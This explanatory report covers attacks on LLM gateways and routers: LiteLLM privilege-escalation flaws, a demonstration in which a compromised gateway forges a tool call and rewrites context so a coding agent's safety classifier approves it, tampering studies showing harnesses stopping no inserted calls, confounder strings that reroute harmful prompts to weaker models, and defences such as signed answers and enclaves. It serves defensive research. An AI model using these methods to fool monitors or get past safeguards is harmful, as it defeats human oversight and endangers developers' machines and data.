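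When a request arrived, LiteLLM checked whether the user's role allowed the route. If it did not, LiteLLM still accepted the request if the route was on the key's list of allowed routes. A key could therefore have more rights than its owner. Ordinary users could also put any routes on the list when they created a key, so a user could list every route and reach the administrator functions. This flaw is listed as CVE-2026-47101 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

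The user could then become an administrator permanently, because LiteLLM let users change any part of their own records, including their role (CVE-2026-47102). An administrator of only one organisation within the gateway could exploit this without the route flaw.

The last step used custom guardrails, which are checks on requests and answers that administrators write in Python. LiteLLM was supposed to run this code in a restricted environment, but the code could still use Python's built-in functions, including those that give access to the operating system. An attacker could submit malicious code as a guardrail and take over the server (CVE-2026-40217).

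The main weakness was that each part of the program relied on an earlier part to check the user's rights. The function that changed roles did not check them itself, and the earlier check that should have kept unsuitable users out was based on a list that users wrote themselves.

The attacker needs an account, but this is a modest requirement in a company that gives every developer a virtual key. Agents use these keys on laptops, where a malicious package could steal one.

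Obsidian Security reported all three flaws on 19 February. LiteLLM's developers merged a partial fix for the guardrail flaw five days later, but Obsidian had still not received a reply six weeks after its report. Most of the other fixes followed between 9 and 24 April. Obsidian dates the first version with all of them, 1.83.14-stable, to 25 April, while The Hacker News (2026) says GitHub lists the release date as 2 May. Either way, the complete fix took more than nine weeks. Obsidian published its research on 11 June, so organisations had at least 40 days to update before then.

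### A forged tool call and a forged safety check

Obsidian Security then showed that an attacker who had compromised the gateway could also take over a user's machine. In the demonstration, a developer connected to the compromised LiteLLM server using Claude Code in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews tool calls in place of the developer. The developer typed only "hello", and the attacker gained a command line on the developer's machine.

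The researchers used a LiteLLM callback, which is code that the gateway runs at set points while handling a request. Organisations use callbacks for tasks such as logging, but a callback can also change the traffic. The malicious callback passed the developer's greeting to the model as usual, then replaced the model's answer with a tool call that the attacker chose. So far, this is the same response tampering that a malicious router can perform.

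Before running the call, Claude Code sent it to the classifier for review, and that request also went through the gateway. The callback recognised the request and rewrote the context so that the action appeared to be allowed. The classifier approved the call, and Claude Code ran it.

The classifier failed because it depended on a connection the attacker controlled. A better classifier would have had the same problem, because it would still have judged a false account of the situation. To be independent of the gateway, the harness would have to send its safety checks by another path, or enforce some limits on the developer's machine without calling a model.

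The callback also removed traces of the forged call from the next request to the provider, so the provider's records would show an ordinary conversation. An investigator who relied on them could miss the attack. The most useful evidence would be on the developer's machine, where the command ran.

Obsidian Security demonstrated the attack on a system that its researchers had set up. The demonstration proves that the attack works against this combination of products, but Obsidian Security did not measure how often it would succeed and did not report that criminals had used it.

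### Flaws after the fix, and functions that remain

Version 1.83.14 blocked Obsidian Security's exploit chain, but researchers kept finding other ways to attack LiteLLM. It was a named target at the hacking competition Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, and STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) describes four separate exploit chains against it.

Attackers could exploit some flaws without an account. Versions from 1.81.16 up to but not including 1.83.7 inserted the key a caller presented directly into a database query. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-42208*, an attacker could send a specially written string in place of a key to read the gateway's database and perhaps change it.

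Shriki describes another such flaw, CVE-2026-59822, in the part of LiteLLM that connects agents to MCP tools. This part accepted both LiteLLM's own keys and tokens meant for outside services such as GitHub. If it did not recognise a credential, it left the check to an outside service and opened a session anyway, so any made-up value worked. A stranger could then use whichever tools the organisation had made available to all users, which might include tools for querying a database or reading files.

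A user with an ordinary account could exploit the flaw that Crosley described in August, which makes a gateway send its provider keys to the user's own server. OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) explains the cause. A request to LiteLLM can contain settings that control where the gateway sends it. The gateway tried to block dangerous settings but did not check every place in a request where a user could put them, so it could accept a new destination and still attach the organisation's provider key.

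Versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 fix this, so Obsidian Security's advice to install at least version 1.83.14 is out of date. The flaw has a "medium" severity score of 6.5, partly because it doesn't let an attacker change anything on the gateway. That score probably understates the damage for an organisation that keeps all its provider keys in one place. In October, Woollacott (2026), in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, reported more flaws and urged users to patch immediately.

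Criminals are looking for these weaknesses. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that decoy servers run by Wiz recorded credential theft, command execution and cryptocurrency mining. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* documents attempts to steal the gateway's master key by making a function that tests the connection to a provider send the key to the attackers' server. Each attacking address appeared on one day only and typically sent exactly 159 requests, which suggests an automated campaign.

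Patches also don't remove powerful functions that LiteLLM gives administrators by design. An administrator can register an MCP server that the gateway starts as a program on its own machine. LiteLLM restricts which commands can start such a server, but Obsidian Security showed that one of the permitted commands could launch any other program. This still worked in version 1.88.0, and Obsidian calls it a trade-off rather than a bug.

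An administrator can also create a route that forwards requests to any address. Shriki found that an attacker with administrator access could use such a route to steal the server's cloud credentials. LiteLLM's developers do not regard this as a vulnerability and have not changed it.

If these functions are left unchanged, an attacker who becomes an administrator by any method, including stealing a password, can probably take over the server without exploiting another flaw. There is still a reasonable case for leaving them, because administrators need to connect tools and services, and every system gives its administrators some dangerous powers.

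Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6% of them, or about 295, either accepted the default master key or asked for no key at all. Gateways on private networks are probably harder to attack from outside, but Wiz did not scan those, so its figures don't show how well they are configured.

### Self-hosted or managed?

Running a gateway is safer than buying access from an anonymous reseller, who can abuse the traffic from the first day. An organisation's own gateway becomes dangerous only if someone breaks in, and the organisation can make a break-in harder.

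The comparison with a reputable managed service is closer. A managed service can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, while each organisation that runs LiteLLM has to notice the fix and install it. But a managed service holds the traffic of many customers, so it is a more valuable target. It also usually must accept connections from the internet, whereas an organisation can put its own gateway on a private network. A private network would have kept outsiders from reaching the flaws that could be exploited without an account.

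The LiteLLM incidents don't show whether self-hosted or managed gateways are safer. Customers of the managed version escaped the March attack, but so did self-hosting users of the official Docker image. In October, the attacker searched the company's internal systems, mainly for keys to AI models, so vendors are targets too. No study compares how often attackers break into self-hosted and managed gateways. LiteLLM's long list of flaws partly reflects its popularity and public source code, which make it easy to examine. A closed service may have a shorter list only because fewer people have examined it.

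A private gateway is probably the better choice for an organisation with staff who can install security fixes within days, because it removes one outside company from the path of its requests. A small team without such staff is likely to be safer with an established managed service under contract. A team that uses only one provider may not need a gateway, since it can connect to the provider directly and avoid adding an intermediary that could be attacked.

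### Hardening that would have helped

Pinning exact versions protects against malicious releases, but it conflicts with updating quickly, which protects against flaws in genuine releases. The table lists four measures, with an assessment of each based on how the attacks worked.

| Measure | Malicious packages, March | Malicious release, October | Three-flaw chain | Redirected provider keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
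| Pin an exact version and wait a day before updating | Prevents it | Prevents it | No help, and delays the fix | No help, and delays the fix |
| Check the image's signature | No help: the attack used PyPI packages | No help: the signature was valid | No help | No help |
| Install security fixes promptly | No help | No help | Prevents it once a fix exists | Prevents it once a fix exists |
| Let the gateway connect only to approved addresses | Can stop secrets leaving the gateway | Can stop secrets leaving the gateway | Does not stop forged tool calls | Prevents most cases |

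Waiting one day before installing routine updates is a good compromise. Both malicious releases were gone from PyPI within two hours, and the October images within three. An extra day adds little to the nine weeks that the fixes for Obsidian Security's chain took. Skipping the wait may be justified when an update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. The pin should identify the exact image by its cryptographic hash, because an attacker can move a label such as "latest" to a different image.

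Obsidian Security advises organisations to treat LiteLLM administrators as if they had full access to the server, and to keep their number small. Having fewer administrators leaves fewer accounts that would give an attacker the whole gateway if stolen, though it would not have stopped users from promoting themselves to administrator. Organisations should also replace the default master key and keep the gateway off the public internet.

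Giving each team its own gateway and its own provider key with a spending limit reduces the loss from a break-in, because an intruder at one gateway can't use the other teams' accounts. Separate keys on a single shared gateway help much less, because someone who takes over the server gets every key. They still make misuse easier to trace and let administrators cancel one key without interrupting the other teams.

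LiteLLM's administration pages don't show callbacks, so an administrator could read those pages and still miss a callback that is rewriting answers. Obsidian Security recommends checking both the configuration file that loads callbacks and the integrity of the installed code. These checks are best run from another machine, because an intruder who controls the gateway can also alter a checking program that runs there.

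After a suspected break-in, an organisation has to replace every credential the gateway could reach, because updating LiteLLM does not cancel keys an attacker has already copied. For the October release, the Korean summary also advises users to delete the malicious files before installing a clean version. Partial clean-ups helped cause both supply-chain attacks. Aqua missed some credentials after the first theft from Trivy, and LiteLLM's staff removed a published key without revoking it.

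## Can a user detect a tampered response, or prove that it was not tampered with?

With the major providers, a user currently can't reliably detect tampering or prove that none occurred. The harness receives only the response from the router or gateway, with no separate copy of what the provider sent. Software on the user's machine can flag tool calls that look dangerous, but it has no original to compare them with.

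Sending the same prompt directly to the provider doesn't recover the original response, because a model often answers the same prompt differently and may choose another sensible command. Comparing many answers can still reveal tampering. Luo and colleagues used a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same model. It flagged 54.2% of the runs in which their router had disguised an altered tool call, well above the test's 5% false-alarm rate. But the test needs many answers, and an agent acts on each one as it arrives.

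### What harnesses do with a tampered call

Fu and colleagues measured how often coding agents stop a malicious tool call that a router has inserted. Their test system, SIDEL, records an ordinary run, then replays the provider's answers with one change at a random turn. Because the other answers stay the same, the researchers can attribute differences in the agent's behaviour to that change.

They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand and tried each one on three real bug reports, which gave 1,200 runs per configuration. They inserted the calls in four ways, each meant to be harder to notice than the one before:

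- The router replaces the whole answer with the malicious call.
- It keeps the answer and adds the malicious call at the end.
- It inserts the call and rewrites the model's explanation to match.
- It generates a new answer by blending two sets of word predictions from the model, one made with the malicious call in view and one without it.

Blending requires the model's raw predictions, so it is more practical for a router that runs an open-weight model itself than for one that forwards requests to a commercial API.

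Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode stopped none of the inserted calls, whichever method the router used. These tests used each harness's most permissive mode, which approves everything, but six stricter configurations also stopped none. They included the plan modes of Claude Code and OpenCode, and the automatic review modes of Claude Code and Cursor.

In plan mode, Claude Code is supposed to read files and propose changes without making any. This restriction was only an instruction in the model's prompt, so it could influence what the model wrote but not what the router added afterwards.

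Automatic review failed because the harness sent its review requests through the same router. Obsidian Security had exploited the same weakness on a LiteLLM gateway. Fu and colleagues do not report how often their router changed a verdict and how often the reviewer approved the call without the router's interference. They also do not explain the result for Claude Code's "acceptEdits" mode. Its name suggests that it approves file edits, but 277 of the 400 malicious calls were shell commands.

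Fu and colleagues excluded Claude Code's default mode, in which a person decides whether to approve an action, so these results do not show that approval prompts are useless. In one run, the agent was fixing a false warning in SQLFluff, a program that checks database code, when the router inserted a command to download a script and run it. The command ran without anyone being asked to approve it, though a developer who saw it might well have refused.

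Tampering is also hard to detect from the finished work. Fu and colleagues ran Claude Code with four different models and replaced one model response in each run. The share of tasks completed fell by about 1 percentage point with the two DeepSeek models and by about 7 points with the Kimi and Qwen models. A developer who gives an agent a few tasks a day would be unlikely to notice drops this small.

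The tests covered only three tasks, with one run for each combination of task and attack. More tasks would probably not change the result much for the permissive modes, because those modes have no check that could block a malicious call. The result for the stricter modes is less certain, because it may depend on how the researchers configured them.

### Filters on the user's machine

A user can add a filter that checks each tool call before the harness runs it. Liu and colleagues tested several defences of this kind, and Crosley reports the results in detail.

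The strictest defense was an allowlist gate, which blocks shell commands that download from an unlisted site or install an unlisted package. It blocked all 1,000 attack samples, half of them rewritten commands and half swapped package names. It also blocked 10 of 1,000 harmless commands, all of them downloads from mirror sites missing from the list.

However, an attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time. The attacker could host the malicious file on a permitted site, or place a script on the machine and run it later with a harmless-looking command. The first method is hard to prevent, because many developers need to download from sites such as GitHub, where anyone can publish. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend the gate only for filtering out obvious attacks.

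Crosley points out that the gate needs a list of packages as well as a list of sites, or it will miss lookalike packages. In Claude Code, the gate must also explicitly refuse any command it can't interpret. If the gate crashes or takes too long, Claude Code falls back on its normal permission rules, and in auto-approve mode the command runs.

Fu and colleagues tested a similar allowlist against their own attacks and got much worse results. They also tried four models as reviewers, which they contacted directly so that the router could not alter the verdicts. The table shows the share of malicious calls that each filter stopped.

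| Filter | Answer replaced | Call added | Explanation rewritten | Answer regenerated | Harmless calls among all calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 30–44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% | 21–26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 9–14% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 41–53% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 15–20% |

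The two allowlists worked in much the same way, so the gap comes mainly from differences between the attacks. Liu and colleagues used unlisted downloads and unlisted packages, which the gate checks for. A quarter of the attacks in SIDEL insert faulty code, and another quarter steal private data. In 123 of the 400 attacks, the malicious call creates or edits a file instead of running a command. Such a call usually contains no download address or package installation for an allowlist to reject.

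The SIDEL figures are probably a better guide to how an allowlist would perform against varied attacks. But Fu and colleagues chose equal numbers of each attack type for comparison, and real attackers may favour downloads. They also don't explain why an allowlist with fixed rules stopped 44% of the calls at one level and 31% at another, even though they used the same 400 attacks throughout.

The reviewers usually did better than the allowlist, but each missed at least a third of the malicious calls, partly because file edits never triggered a review. Edits made up 49 of the 400 attacks, so even a perfect reviewer would have stopped only about 88%.

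Filters work less well when the attack is a weakness in otherwise normal code. Luo and colleagues set several detectors to allow false alarms in 5% of cases and tested them on such attacks. The best one, which looks for text to which a model assigns a low probability, caught 30% of the altered solutions to short programming problems and 9% of the altered Django repairs. A rule-based policy checker caught none.

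Defences against prompt injection help only partly. Luo and colleagues tested four of them on the AgentDojo tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. Without a defence, tampering succeeded in 74.6% of cases. With a defence, it still succeeded in 46% to 53%, and the agent completed noticeably fewer of the user's tasks.

One of the four, CaMeL, has the model write a short program and controls how untrusted data moves through it. The attack's success rate against CaMeL was initially 14.5%, but it rose to 50.1% when the router inserted its action into the program itself. CaMeL treats the program as trusted because its design assumes that the program came from the model.

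### What an alert is worth

Liu and colleagues also tested anomaly screening, which scores each tool call on features such as risky shell patterns and random-looking arguments. It flagged 89.0% of plainly rewritten calls, but only about half of the swapped packages and about half of the attacks that wait for a trigger. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls.

Those numbers may sound useful, but tampering is likely to be rare. Suppose that a router rewrites 1 call in 1,000, and that an agent makes 100,000 calls:

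- The router tampers with 100 calls, and the screen flags 89 of them.
- The other 99,900 calls are genuine, and the screen flags 6.7% of them, or about 6,693.
- The share of alerts that are right is 89 / (89 + 6,693), or about 1.3%.

Only about one alert in 76 would be correct, and if the router were honest, every alert would be false. An agent that makes 200 calls a day would trigger about 13 false alerts daily, so its user would probably start to dismiss them.

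A stricter setting that limits false alarms to 1% helps a little. At that setting, the screen caught 43.5% of the rewritten calls and almost none of the swapped packages. In the same example, about 4% of its alerts about rewritten calls would be right. If the router tampered with 1 call in 100, about 12% of the alerts at the original setting would be right. Liu and colleagues suggest using the screen to decide which calls to review first.

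The allowlist gate has the same problem to a lesser degree. Even if it caught every attack, only about 9% of its alerts in this example would be for real attacks. But its false alarms are easier to fix, because a user only has to add a missing mirror site to the list once. All these rates come from samples that the researchers generated, so they may differ in ordinary use.

A log can't stop an attack, but it can show afterward which sessions used a bad router and which credentials the user needs to replace. Liu and colleagues tested one that stores each request and answer along with the router's address, at about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. The log can't prove that the provider sent a different answer, because it records only the answer the router delivered.

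### How a provider could sign its answers

The provider could digitally sign each answer with a private key to prove that it wasn't altered. The user's software would check the signature with the matching public key. A router doesn't have the private key, so it can't produce a valid signature for an altered tool call. Many email servers already use a similar system, called DKIM, to show that a message came from the domain it names.

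Liu and colleagues propose that the signature cover the model's name, the tool's name and arguments, the reason the answer ended, and a nonce, which is a value the client creates for one request only. Luo and colleagues built a working system called sign-c. For each answer, it signs a short record:

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(*κ*(*q*)), *H*(*κ*(*c*))⟩

Here *s* is the session, *t* is the turn, *q* is the request and *c* is the part of the answer that the harness acts on, mainly the tool calls in order. The hash function *H* produces a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Before hashing, *κ* puts the data into a standard form, because honest routers often reorder fields or change the spacing, and these harmless changes would otherwise invalidate the signature.

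A small program on the user's machine computes the same record from the request it sent and the answer it received. If the record doesn't match the signature, the program discards the answer before the harness can act on it.

The signature has to cover the request as well as the answer. Otherwise, the router could change the user's question and deliver a correctly signed answer to the wrong question.

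The signature also has to show that the answer is new. Otherwise, a router could keep a legitimate signed command to delete a temporary folder and deliver it again later, when the folder contains something valuable. A nonce prevents this because the client accepts only an answer that contains the value it has just created. In sign-c, the session and turn serve the same purpose.

The user's software must also be configured in advance to check for the provider's signature. If it isn't, a router can remove the signature and the answer will look like an ordinary unsigned one. With sign-c, the software either gets the provider's public key over a direct connection or comes with the key included. The router must not control either channel.

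Streaming adds a complication, because the answer arrives in pieces. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes linking the pieces in a chain. The chain starts from a hash of the request, and each new piece updates it:

*chain*ᵢ = *H*(*chain*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*ᵢ)

*H*ᵢ is the hash of piece *i*, and ‖ joins the two values. If a router removes, adds or reorders a piece, the final value no longer matches the signed one. The signature protects the user only if the harness waits for it before acting. Xie and colleagues point out that an agent may act on an early piece before a check at the end of the stream can stop it.

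Guan also allows for routers that change traffic for good reasons, such as adding default settings or removing sensitive text. Each trusted router signs a receipt that links what it received to what it passed on. The user can then see which router made a change, though the receipt doesn't show the change was correct.

In tests, sign-c rejected all 411 tampered coding answers and accepted all 694 genuine AgentDojo answers. It added a median of about 3 milliseconds to requests that took the model nearly 18 seconds. But no provider took part, and the researchers ran the signing program themselves. Their tests with untampered traffic covered reordered fields and changed spacing but not conversion between providers' formats, so a router that converts answers might cause false rejections.

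Sign-c also doesn't cover the model's ordinary prose, so a router could still insert advice to run a harmful command by hand. A signature on the answer doesn't stop a router from copying secrets from the request, either. Sign-c has a separate encryption layer that can hide the request from the router, but this layer also needs decryption software on the provider's side.

### Does any provider sign its answers?

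In April 2026, Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls, and no mechanism for doing so in the MCP specification. In October, Crosley wrote that provider signatures had still not arrived. Flores (2026) writes in *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register*, a draft proposal for an internet standard, that people who receive an answer can't establish which model produced it.

Because sign-c needs only one key pair per provider and one signature per answer, overhead doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to adoption. Providers may have little interest in helping people who buy access from resellers that break their terms, although signatures would also protect customers of legitimate gateways. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* addresses this incentive problem by proposing protections in stages, each of which immediately benefits those who adopt it.

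At least one small provider, EigenLabs, signs its answers. According to its *Verify Signature*, every answer from its EigenAI service carries a signature over a network identifier, the model's name, the prompt and the output. The signed fields don't include a nonce (a value used only once), so an old answer to the same prompt would still pass the check.

EigenLabs also joins the four parts without separators. As described, this would let a router add text to the end of the prompt and then present that text as the beginning of the answer. The joined text would be identical, so the signature would still be valid even though the answer had been altered.

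### A router that can't read the traffic

Xie and colleagues designed a router called AEGIS that needs no help from the provider. It handles readable requests and answers only inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't read or change. The hardware can produce an attestation, which is a signed statement of exactly which code is running in the enclave. AEGIS uses attestation as follows:

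1. The operator publishes the source code of the enclave program. The user, or a coding agent working for the user, reviews the code, builds it and records a hash of the result.
2. At the start of a session, a small program on the user's machine sends the enclave a nonce. The enclave returns an attestation that contains the hash of its code, the nonce and a hash of its encryption certificate.
3. The user's program checks all of these. If any check fails, it sends nothing. If they all pass, it encrypts the request so that only this enclave can read it.
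4. The enclave asks the rest of the router which provider account to use. The router can choose a provider by name but can't supply an address, because the enclave program contains a fixed list of destinations.
5. The enclave forwards the body of the request unchanged and returns the answer unchanged. The rest of the router receives token counts for billing, but none of the text.

AEGIS can protect secrets as well as tool calls because the check comes before the request. In tests, all four attacks that Liu and colleagues described worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. AEGIS doesn't try to recognise attacks, so a hidden trigger gives the operator no advantage.

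The protection depends on the enclave code being trustworthy, so Xie and colleagues kept it short enough to review. The trusted part of the router has 851 lines. A broader count gives 1,236, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source gateway. The operator must also record each release in a public log, which makes it hard to show different users different versions.

To test whether the code is practical to review, the researchers planted ten faults in it. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. This is encouraging, but a malicious author would probably hide a fault more carefully than researchers preparing a test.

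AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with roughly a second for the model call. The same relay without an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounted for only about 2. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request, a size that a long agent conversation could approach, but even that delay would be hard to notice.

### What attestation leaves open

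AEGIS is less convenient than an ordinary router. It forwards each request in the provider's own format, so a harness that uses OpenAI's format needs a converter, which the user could run locally, to reach Google's Gemini through it. An organisation that filters prompts or keeps full audit logs at its gateway would also have to do this elsewhere, because the gateway's operator can no longer read the text.

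The protection also ends at the service that receives the request. One of the three services that Xie and colleagues connected to AEGIS was OpenRouter, which is itself a router and can read what it receives. They suggest that an enclave could require an attestation from the next router before forwarding a request, but their prototype does not do this.

The router operator can still see the size and timing of messages, the account used and the number of tokens. Xie and colleagues cite earlier research that reconstructed text from token lengths in an encrypted, streamed answer. A router operator is well placed to do this because they can send their own prompts through the same accounts and observe the resulting traffic. Padding the messages would hide their sizes, but AEGIS does not yet pad them.

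Users must also trust the hardware. The prototype runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, and its guarantees assume that Amazon's isolation and attestation work correctly. Researchers have broken other kinds of enclave with side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as memory access patterns. Xie and colleagues exclude such attacks from their analysis. Their design also relies on the ordinary certificate system to identify providers, so an attacker with a fraudulently issued certificate could impersonate a provider.

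Attested gateways are already available commercially. Phala runs one, and its current instructions tell customers to check the gateway's attestation before they send a request. The gateway then issues a signed receipt with hashes of the exact request and answer. Xie and colleagues, however, classed Phala's service among those that customers verify only after sending.

An ordinary program that connects to Phala's address does not verify the attestation or the receipts, so the customer needs Phala's verification software or its local proxy to check them. Phala also warns that the word "verified" in a receipt is not enough, because the customer still has to check the receipt's signature and the gateway's attestation. A developer who only changes the router address in a harness would therefore get an attested gateway but no proof that the answers are genuine.

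## What risks come from letting software choose among several models?

A router can expose its users even if it forwards everything without altering it, because some models resist attacks better than others and providers handle data differently. Anyone who can influence which model the software picks can steer a request to the one that suits their purpose.

### How added text changes the choice

A typical model selector chooses between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, write the usual rule like this:

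*R*(*x*) = strong model if *S*(*x*) ≥ *τ*, otherwise weak model

Here *x* is the request, *S* is a function that scores how difficult the request looks, and *τ* is a threshold. The operator sets *τ* using a sample of ordinary requests, so that a chosen share, such as half, goes to the strong model. The scoring function must be much cheaper to run than the strong model, or the selector would save no money, so it is often a small classifier. Odd text can make this classifier score a request wrongly even when the models behind it handle the text well.

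Shafran and colleagues attacked the four selectors that come with RouteLLM. Adding a plain instruction to treat the request as complex did not work well, but adding a short string of mostly meaningless tokens, which they call a confounder gadget, did. Their search program starts with a row of exclamation marks. It then picks a random position, tries 32 replacement tokens there and keeps the highest-scoring version, repeating these steps up to 100 times. The search doesn't need a real request, so the attacker can put the finished string in front of any request.

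When the researchers could compute the selector's scores, their strings moved 73% to 100% of the weak model's requests to the strong one. Strings built using one selector and used against another were less reliable, succeeding 16% to 100% of the time, depending on the pairing.

In 2024, researchers tested 40 strings on commercial routing services by adding them to requests. On Unify, the strings moved 79% to 91% of the weak model's requests to the stronger model and multiplied the bill by about 1.7. On NotDiamond, they moved only 15% to 21% in the main test. On OpenRouter, nine strings sent every request to GPT-4o, which raised the cost more than eightfold, and the others had no effect. OpenRouter's selector chose among only three models at the time, so this result may not apply to its current Auto Router.

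Moving requests to a stronger model mostly costs somebody money, but moving them to a weaker one can remove a safeguard. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the same four selectors, using GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. Of 250 prompts that asked for harmful content, GPT-4o alone gave harmful answers to 10.4% and Mixtral alone to 76.0%. The table shows the rate when a selector chose between the two.

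| How the selector scores requests | Harmful answers, no added text | Harmful answers, most effective attack |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (learned scores for each pairing of model and request) | 42.8% | 73.4% |
| Similarity to earlier requests | 45.2% | 58.9% |
| Small text classifier (BERT) | 45.2% | 52.4% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 40.4% | 50.8% |

The attack on the matrix factorisation selector sent 96% of the prompts to Mixtral, so the system was barely safer than Mixtral alone. The attacks worked less well on the other selectors, probably because strange added text tends to make a request look harder. Two of the three attack methods slightly reduced the number of harmful answers when used against the language-model selector.

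An attacker can sometimes steer a router with a plain phrase instead of an optimised string. Zhang and colleagues cite a news report that putting "Respond quickly" before a harmful question made the router inside GPT-5 pick a faster, less secure model.

In these tests, the attacker controlled the text before a short question. An agent's request also contains files and web pages, so the people who write those might be able to influence the selector too. But neither set of tests used a working agent, and a short string may have less effect in a request that contains a whole coding session.

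Filters can catch such strings, but an attacker can sometimes adapt the strings to evade them. Shafran and colleagues first tried filtering by perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. For one selector, a perplexity threshold caught 97% of the altered requests and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. The researchers then changed their search to prefer natural-looking strings, and the same threshold caught none of the altered requests.

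Zhang and colleagues trained a detector that compares each new request with several known normal ones and takes a majority vote. They report that it caught nearly all existing attacks, with false alarms on a few per cent of normal requests. However, they trained it on examples of such attacks, so it may do worse against strings designed to evade it. For sensitive work, a user can avoid the problem by specifying one model and turning the selector off.

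### When errors choose the model

Outages and rate limits also determine which model a router uses when it has a list of backups. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes how one failure can lead to another. Suppose 100 requests move at once to a backup provider that accepts 15 a minute. Most of them receive an error. If they are all retried exactly two seconds later, they collide again, and the backup never recovers. Longer, random waits spread the requests out.

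If the list has a third model, the overflow requests may go to it. On a shared gateway, another user could cause this deliberately by using up the quota for the preferred model. The attacker would not need to see or change anyone's request.

OpenRouter's backup lists also apply to refusals, so a prompt that one model refuses may go to a less strict one. This helps when the refusal was a mistake, but it can also let a harmful prompt through if any model on the list will answer it.

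Providers sometimes switch models themselves. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents under restrictive security policies, ran Claude Fable 5 behind a gateway that recorded which model answered each request. When the provider's classifiers flagged a request as potentially dangerous, a fallback model answered it. The fallback answered 29.9% of all requests, including at least one in 27.6% of the 801 trials. The provider had reported fallback answers in 20.9% of trials on the same benchmark. The technical tasks in this test set off security classifiers unusually often, so the share in ordinary work is probably lower.

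This switch is a safety measure because it keeps some requests away from the more capable model. But it is also another way for text in a request to change which model responds. A developer who chose Fable 5 for its resistance to attack would also need to know how resistant the fallback model is.

### Why the weakest reachable model matters

Consider an invented example. A prompt injection succeeds 0.5% of the time on model A and 10% of the time on model B. The selector sends four fifths of the traffic to A and one fifth to B. The average success rate is:

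0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.4%

An attacker who controls the selection can send every attempt to B and succeed 10% of the time, about four times the average. Partial control also raises the success rate. If added text moves half of A's requests to B, then B handles 60% of the attempts and 6.2% of all attempts succeed.

An attacker who cannot control the selector can still make repeated attempts. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10% if model A handles all the traffic, 38% if model B handles a fifth of it, and 88% if B handles all of it. Using both models therefore loses much of the protection that A alone would provide.

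Real models differ by similar amounts. In a public competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents running on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap can also be large inside a single harness. On legal tasks in OpenClaw, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that injections succeeded 65.0% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 12.5% with Claude Opus 4.6. The two tests used different attacks, so their percentages are not comparable.

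A model's price and capability are poor guides to how well it resists attacks. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 (26.3%) than against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%). In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the most expensive model refused half of the attacks and the cheapest refused 38%, although the most expensive cost about 20 times as much per case. If software selects models only by cost and answer quality, the model it treats as stronger may be more vulnerable to injection. Operators need to test every model the software can select, including backups, with the tools and permissions it will have.

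### When a reseller supplies a different model

A customer who names a single model may still not get it. A dishonest reseller can send requests to a cheaper model and charge for the advertised one. The customer's security tests of the advertised model then don't cover the model that answers the requests.

Customers can't inspect the model behind a reseller's API, so auditors compare its answers with those from the official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* did this for eight models at each of three unofficial resellers. Its main tool, LLMmap, sends a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. The paper reports that 11 of the 24 services (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but their answers were unusually far from the official ones.

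In a trial where the researchers knew which model was answering, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time. At that rate, false alarms would account for about one of the 11 failures, so most of them probably reflect real differences. But four of the 11 matched a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, so they are not clear cases of a cheap model replacing an expensive one.

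An identification test matched two services sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Yet the services scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, which is a surprisingly small gap for such a small model. The identification test may have detected a real difference from GPT-5 but named the wrong replacement.

A service can also pass the identity test and still perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the test at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84% to about 37%. The researchers suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model could reason. Price did not predict how far a service's accuracy fell.

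Newer audits are much cheaper. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that asks a model to pick an item from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Different models tend to pick different items, so the auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts with stored answers from the official API.

For each question, a chi-squared test gives a value *p*ⱼ, the probability of a difference at least this large if both services answer in the same way. The audit combines the five values:

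*T* = (1/5) × Σ tan[π(½ − *p*ⱼ)]

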